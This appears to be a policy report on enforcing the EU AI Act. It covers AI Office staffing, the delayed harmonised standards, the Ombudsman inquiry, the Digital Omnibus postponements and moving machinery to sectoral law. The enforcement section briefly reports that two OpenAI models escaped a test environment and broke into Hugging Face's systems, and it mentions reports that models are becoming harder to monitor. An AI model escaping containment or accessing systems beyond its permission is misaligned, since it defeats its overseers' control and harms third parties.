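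Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, thinks the main remaining gap is between these two teams. In the paper that Uuk summarises, she recommends that they link their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. Sharing a department makes this easier, but the restriction on sharing information will limit their cooperation.

### Coordination of national authorities

For all other AI systems, the Office helps national authorities apply the law consistently. It prepares guidelines and templates and acts as the secretariat of the AI Board. The Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026 under the Irish presidency of the Council, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the member states compared their experience with market surveillance and prohibited practices,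 and decided that the Board should elect its own chair for two-year terms.

In the same month, the Office published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some organisations will have to complete before they use a high-risk system. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the template. The Office can also set up an EU-level regulatory sandbox, where companies test new systems in a controlled environment with regulators' help, but only for systems it supervises.

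Coordination requires member states to have authorities in place, and each state was supposed to name a single contact point by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight had notified the Commission, according to a briefing by Parliament's research service reported by the journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The delay also affects the Office's own cases, because national authorities must request investigations through these contact points.

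### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

Days before the new powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the Office's evaluation unit at 36. Virkkunen gave a figure of over 40 for the AI safety unit in June, and the New York Times reported about 40 in September. The sources may have counted different groups, but all three figures are small for a unit that has to test the world's most advanced models.

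The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the code of practice for general-purpose models or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

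In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. According to the Rapporteur article in Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are still an early step that could lead to an evaluation or a fine.

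The Commission has drafted detailed rules for proceedings against AI systems, covering companies' access to the case file and the time limits for enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Such protection matters because the office is small and relies on outside tips. The institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, also publishes Uuk's newsletter.

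#### Criticism of pace and resources

Voss, who belongs to the same German party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He wants the Office to use its powers more actively.

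Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the enforcement team to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. In another open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain call for the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend largely on what providers declare about their own models. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market.

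Virkkunen replied in June that the safety unit had the technical expertise and that compliance with requests for information and model access would become mandatory in August. In the autumn, she praised the Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents and said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules while seeking an international agreement. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic partly support her view, but they do not resolve Voss's complaint about speed, because the Commission was still gathering information four months after the attack.

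The New York Times describes the Hugging Face attack as a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. If that exemption covers the attack, the Office would lack the power to punish it even with 160 staff.

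## Virkkunen and Séjourné since December 2024: standards, machinery and product law

Thierry Breton resigned on 16 September 2024, although France had nominated him for a second term. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, his resignation letter alleged that Ursula von der Leyen had asked President Emmanuel Macron by phone for a different candidate, and that France would receive only a minor portfolio if Breton stayed. His replacement, the outgoing French foreign minister Stéphane Séjourné, became an executive vice-president.

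When the new Commission took office on 1 December, von der Leyen divided Breton's three departments among three commissioners. Henna Virkkunen took DG CNECT, Séjourné DG GROW, and Andrius Kubilius the defence and space department. The Commission's allocation decision also listed the units that would move by February 2025. DG GROW gave up its work on skills, professions and tourism, and gained two units that run the investment programme InvestEU. The decision listed no changes for DG CNECT, and no unit for AI, standards or product law moved between the two departments.

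The officials therefore kept their tasks but lost the shared commissioner who could settle disputes between them. Virkkunen and Séjourné are both executive vice-presidents, so neither can overrule the other.

### What von der Leyen asked of them

In the European Commission's mission letter to Virkkunen (2024), von der Leyen treated AI mostly as a technology to promote. She wanted supercomputing capacity for AI start-ups within 100 days, a strategy for new industrial uses and a European AI research council. She also asked for AI to become "safer and more trustworthy", but did not mention the AI Act or the AI Office. She did ask for quick enforcement of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

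The AI Act was covered by a general instruction to implement the EU's digital rules in a timely and predictable way. Virkkunen was to prioritise "guidance and standardisation that facilitates compliance" and to check within a year whether the rules suited smaller companies.

Séjourné was not responsible for AI regulation, but the European Commission's *Stéphane Séjourné* page gives him the task of speeding up the development of important standards, following an evaluation of the 2012 Standardisation Regulation. In *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, he told Parliament that he would first assess whether the regulation needed changing. He wanted to take account of recent court rulings and simplify the system without losing the technical knowledge of companies and other participants.

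Virkkunen needed usable AI standards, and Séjourné was responsible for the rules under which the standards bodies produce them. Both had instructions or plans to remove overlaps between EU laws. Removing these overlaps later became the main argument for changing how the AI Act applies to products.

### Why the AI standards are late

CEN and CENELEC missed the 30 April 2025 deadline for the high-risk AI standards. The deadline was very ambitious because it gave them just under two years, while the Commission now estimates that a European standard takes six years on average. The Commission also did not replace its original request with one based on the final law until 2025.

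In February 2025, about a dozen officials from DG CNECT and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reviewed all the draft standards. They used a checklist under which requirements must be clear and tests reproducible. A standard that only required a manufacturer to test a system "sufficiently" would fail, because two laboratories could apply it and reach different results. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission reported problems with how detailed the drafts' technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

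The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found it unsuitable for the Act's requirement of a quality management system because its aims and its definition of "risk" differed fundamentally from the Act's. A company could manage the risks to its own objectives well and still sell a system that endangers other people.

DG CNECT does most of the Commission's work on the content of these standards. When the Ombudsman asked which departments observed the meetings of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the standards, the Commission named seven officials, all from DG CNECT, including five from the AI Office's Regulation and Compliance unit. The officials explain the law and comment on drafts but cannot vote. AI Office staff, with help from the Joint Research Centre, will also assess the finished standards rather than leaving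 this to outside consultants, as the Commission can for other product laws.

No AI standard carried a presumption of conformity when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council still cited the "delayed availability of standards" as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The Commission could have written common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so "at this stage". It preferred to keep supporting JTC 21 and possibly issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This approach has a practical justification, because common specifications would require the same technical choices that the experts were struggling with. However, guidance is a weaker substitute because it does not give a company the presumption of conformity.

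### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened the inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21, make consultants name their clients, and open minutes and working documents to the public. It also argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

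The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how the standards bodies develop them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The European Ombudsman added that following a standard can in practice be a company's only way to show it complies with the law.

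The Commission accepted that it must monitor the work and check the result, but said it could not interfere in the technical content if a standard met the legal requirements. It rejected the demand for open working documents, arguing that the 2024 judgment does not apply to a draft because a draft has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal. The Commission also said it could not publish the experts' affiliations because it did not have them. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

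The Commission addressed the balance of interests by citing a March 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Lewis and colleagues that large multinational companies supply most of the experts. The "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, and the Commission cannot rule this out without knowing who pays them.

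Groups representing small businesses and consumers have some influence over the standards. Small Business Standards chairs the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU for all its standardisation work. Their involvement weakens the claim that industry controls the process, but it does not meet the demand for disclosure.

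### New dates for high-risk systems

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The final text dates from 8 July, less than four weeks before the first high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
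| AI in Annex I products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed that the rules apply some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these more easily, but the rules will now apply even if the standards are late again.

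The standards were late, and many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act requires. The extra time will not help much if those authorities and bodies are still missing in 2027.

The postponement also affects products sold after the new dates. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A lift company that introduced a door controller in July 2028 could sell identical ones for years, while a rival that introduced a similar controller a month later would have to comply from the start.

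### The dispute over Section A

Industry groups and Parliament proposed moving all the Section A laws in Annex I to Section B, the most far-reaching proposal in the negotiations. The AI requirements would then have applied to products covered by those laws only through the products' own sectoral rules.

The main argument for this was that it would reduce duplication. A manufacturer of lifts or medical devices already has to assess risks, keep technical documentation and monitor its products. Under Section A, it must also work out how the AI Act's versions of these duties fit with its existing ones. If the AI requirements were in the sectoral law, the manufacturer could follow one text, and product specialists could adapt the requirements to the product. The delay to the AI standards strengthened this argument, because manufacturers faced a second set of requirements without the technical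 detail the standards were meant to provide.

The argument against the move was that the two sets of rules address different risks. In the omnibus, Parliament and the Council list bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness, third-party attacks and a lack of transparency as risks specific to AI. They describe the Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it. The Act already lets manufacturers combine their AI risk and quality management with the systems they use under product law.

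Moving a law to Section B also creates a gap, because the direct AI requirements stop applying at once, while their replacements apply only after the Commission or the legislators write them into the sectoral law. Moving all eleven Section A entries other than machinery would have meant repeating this work across many sectors, with a risk that similar AI systems would face different rules in a toy and a lift. It would also have shifted much of the responsibility for AI in products from DG CNECT to DG GROW and DG SANTE.

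The opponents' case is stronger for products whose laws barely cover software, because a move would leave the largest gap there. Industry's complaint about paperwork is harder to dismiss, but it better supports removing specific duplicate duties than removing the whole Act.

The final compromise largely follows that reasoning. Parliament and the Council moved only machinery out of Section A. The Commission is due to adopt rules limiting duplicate AI duties for the remaining Section A products by 2 August 2027. These rules can cover matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and quality management, but must not reduce the overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend this by another three, so manufacturers may not know the final rules until February 2028, six months before they apply.

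The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of duties, and ask the standards bodies for joint standards covering both the AI Act and the product laws, which are supposed to build on standards already published for each law. The joint standards could spare a lift company much duplicate testing, but the experts cannot finish them until the basic AI standards exist.

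Parliament and the Council justified the exception for machinery by "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", which does not explain why machines differ from lifts or toys. One relevant difference from lifts is that the 2023 Machinery Regulation already covers safety components that use machine learning, whereas the older Lifts Directive has no such rule.

### An AI safety component in a metal press

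Suppose a metal press has a camera system that stops the tool when a worker's hand comes too close. The system's behaviour evolves through machine learning, so the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess it. This also makes it a high-risk AI system under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, before and after the change, because that test still applies to Section B products.

| | Before: machinery in Section A | After: machinery in Section B |
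|---|---|---|
| Main source of AI requirements | AI Act | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has amended it |
| Date for AI requirements | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 |
| Assessment | Machinery procedure | Machinery procedure |
| Standards for the AI requirements | AI Act standards | Machinery standards, or AI Act standards until those exist |

Originally, the AI Act would have covered the reliability of the camera system, and the Machinery Regulation would have covered the safety of the whole press. Now the Machinery Regulation will contain both kinds of requirement.

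The Commission must adopt delegated acts to add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the essential health and safety requirements. Delegated acts are a type of secondary law that the Commission can use to amend less essential parts of a regulation. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act.

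The manufacturer's paperwork becomes simpler, but the rules also change for the factory that uses the press. Article 26 of the AI Act would have required the factory to follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs. That article no longer applies directly to machinery, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. Workplace safety law still protects the operator, but it may not contain the same AI-specific duties.

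Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the delegated acts and can extend that by another two, so the Commission should adopt them by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the August deadline. If it is late, the general requirement that the press be safe will still apply, but the AI-specific requirements will be missing, which is the legal gap that Parliament and the Council said they wanted to avoid.

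The omnibus assigns the delegated acts to "the Commission" without naming a department. DG GROW will probably draft them, because it is responsible for the Machinery Regulation that they will amend. DG CNECT would then comment on the draft as an interested department. This would reverse their roles on the AI Act, but DG GROW would still depend partly on DG CNECT's work, because until there are machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can use the standards that JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity with the new machinery requirements.

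### The standardisation proposal of October 2026

The EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) summarises a hearing that this advisory body of employers, workers and other groups organised in March. At the hearing, Guillaume Roty, who heads DG GROW's standards policy unit, presented the revision of the Standardisation Regulation as a core part of the Commission's plan for competitiveness.

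The regulation the Commission proposed on 6 October (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026) would replace the 2012 Standardisation Regulation. Séjourné presented it as a way for Europe to keep setting rules instead of following standards designed elsewhere. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which works on openness in IT.

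EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the main measures. Their likely effects on AI standards differ considerably:

- **Deadlines:** The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests. The AI request already had one, so a new deadline would help only if it were realistic or if missing it had consequences.
- **Common specifications:** The proposal clarifies when the Commission can use them as a fallback. It already has this power under the AI Act, but clearer conditions could make it easier to decide when to stop waiting for JTC 21.
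- **Interim deliverables:** Companies could use intermediate results to support their conformity assessment while experts finish the full standard. This could help AI providers most, since parts of the work may be ready long before the rest.
- **Outside specifications:** The Commission could make more use of technical specifications from other organisations, under certain conditions. Its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that many would still need substantial changes before they fitted the AI Act.

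The Commission also wants stronger rules on participation and transparency, and free online access to standards developed under EU law. These measures respond to some of the concerns from the Ombudsman's inquiry, but free access to finished standards would not by itself reveal who wrote the drafts.

The Commission expects these changes together to cut the average development time from six years to four. Even at that pace, standards requested in May 2023 would be ready in May 2027, two years after the original deadline and seven months before the first high-risk rules now apply. Parliament and the Council must still negotiate the proposal, so JTC 21 will probably have to finish much of its current work under the old regulation. The changes are more likely to help with later revisions of the AI standards and with the new machinery standards.

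### The planned European Product Act

*Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, published by KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, describes the standardisation revision as one of three running in parallel under the name European Product Act. The other two concern the New Legislative Framework, the common template for product laws, and the Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019. The Commission planned to present the standardisation proposal by the end of September 2026 and missed that date by less than a week. EUbusiness reports that proposal but does not mention proposals for the other two revisions.

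A new template would not necessarily change the AI Act. Legislators copy the current one into individual laws, so they might have to amend the Act before new procedures or definitions applied to AI. If they instead made the new template directly binding, they would have to decide how it relates to the Act's own rules on standards and assessment.

Changes to market surveillance could have a more direct effect. National authorities use the 2019 regulation when they check AI systems, and so does the AI Office for the systems it supervises. If DG GROW leads the revision, it will draft rules that DG CNECT has to use in its own investigations.
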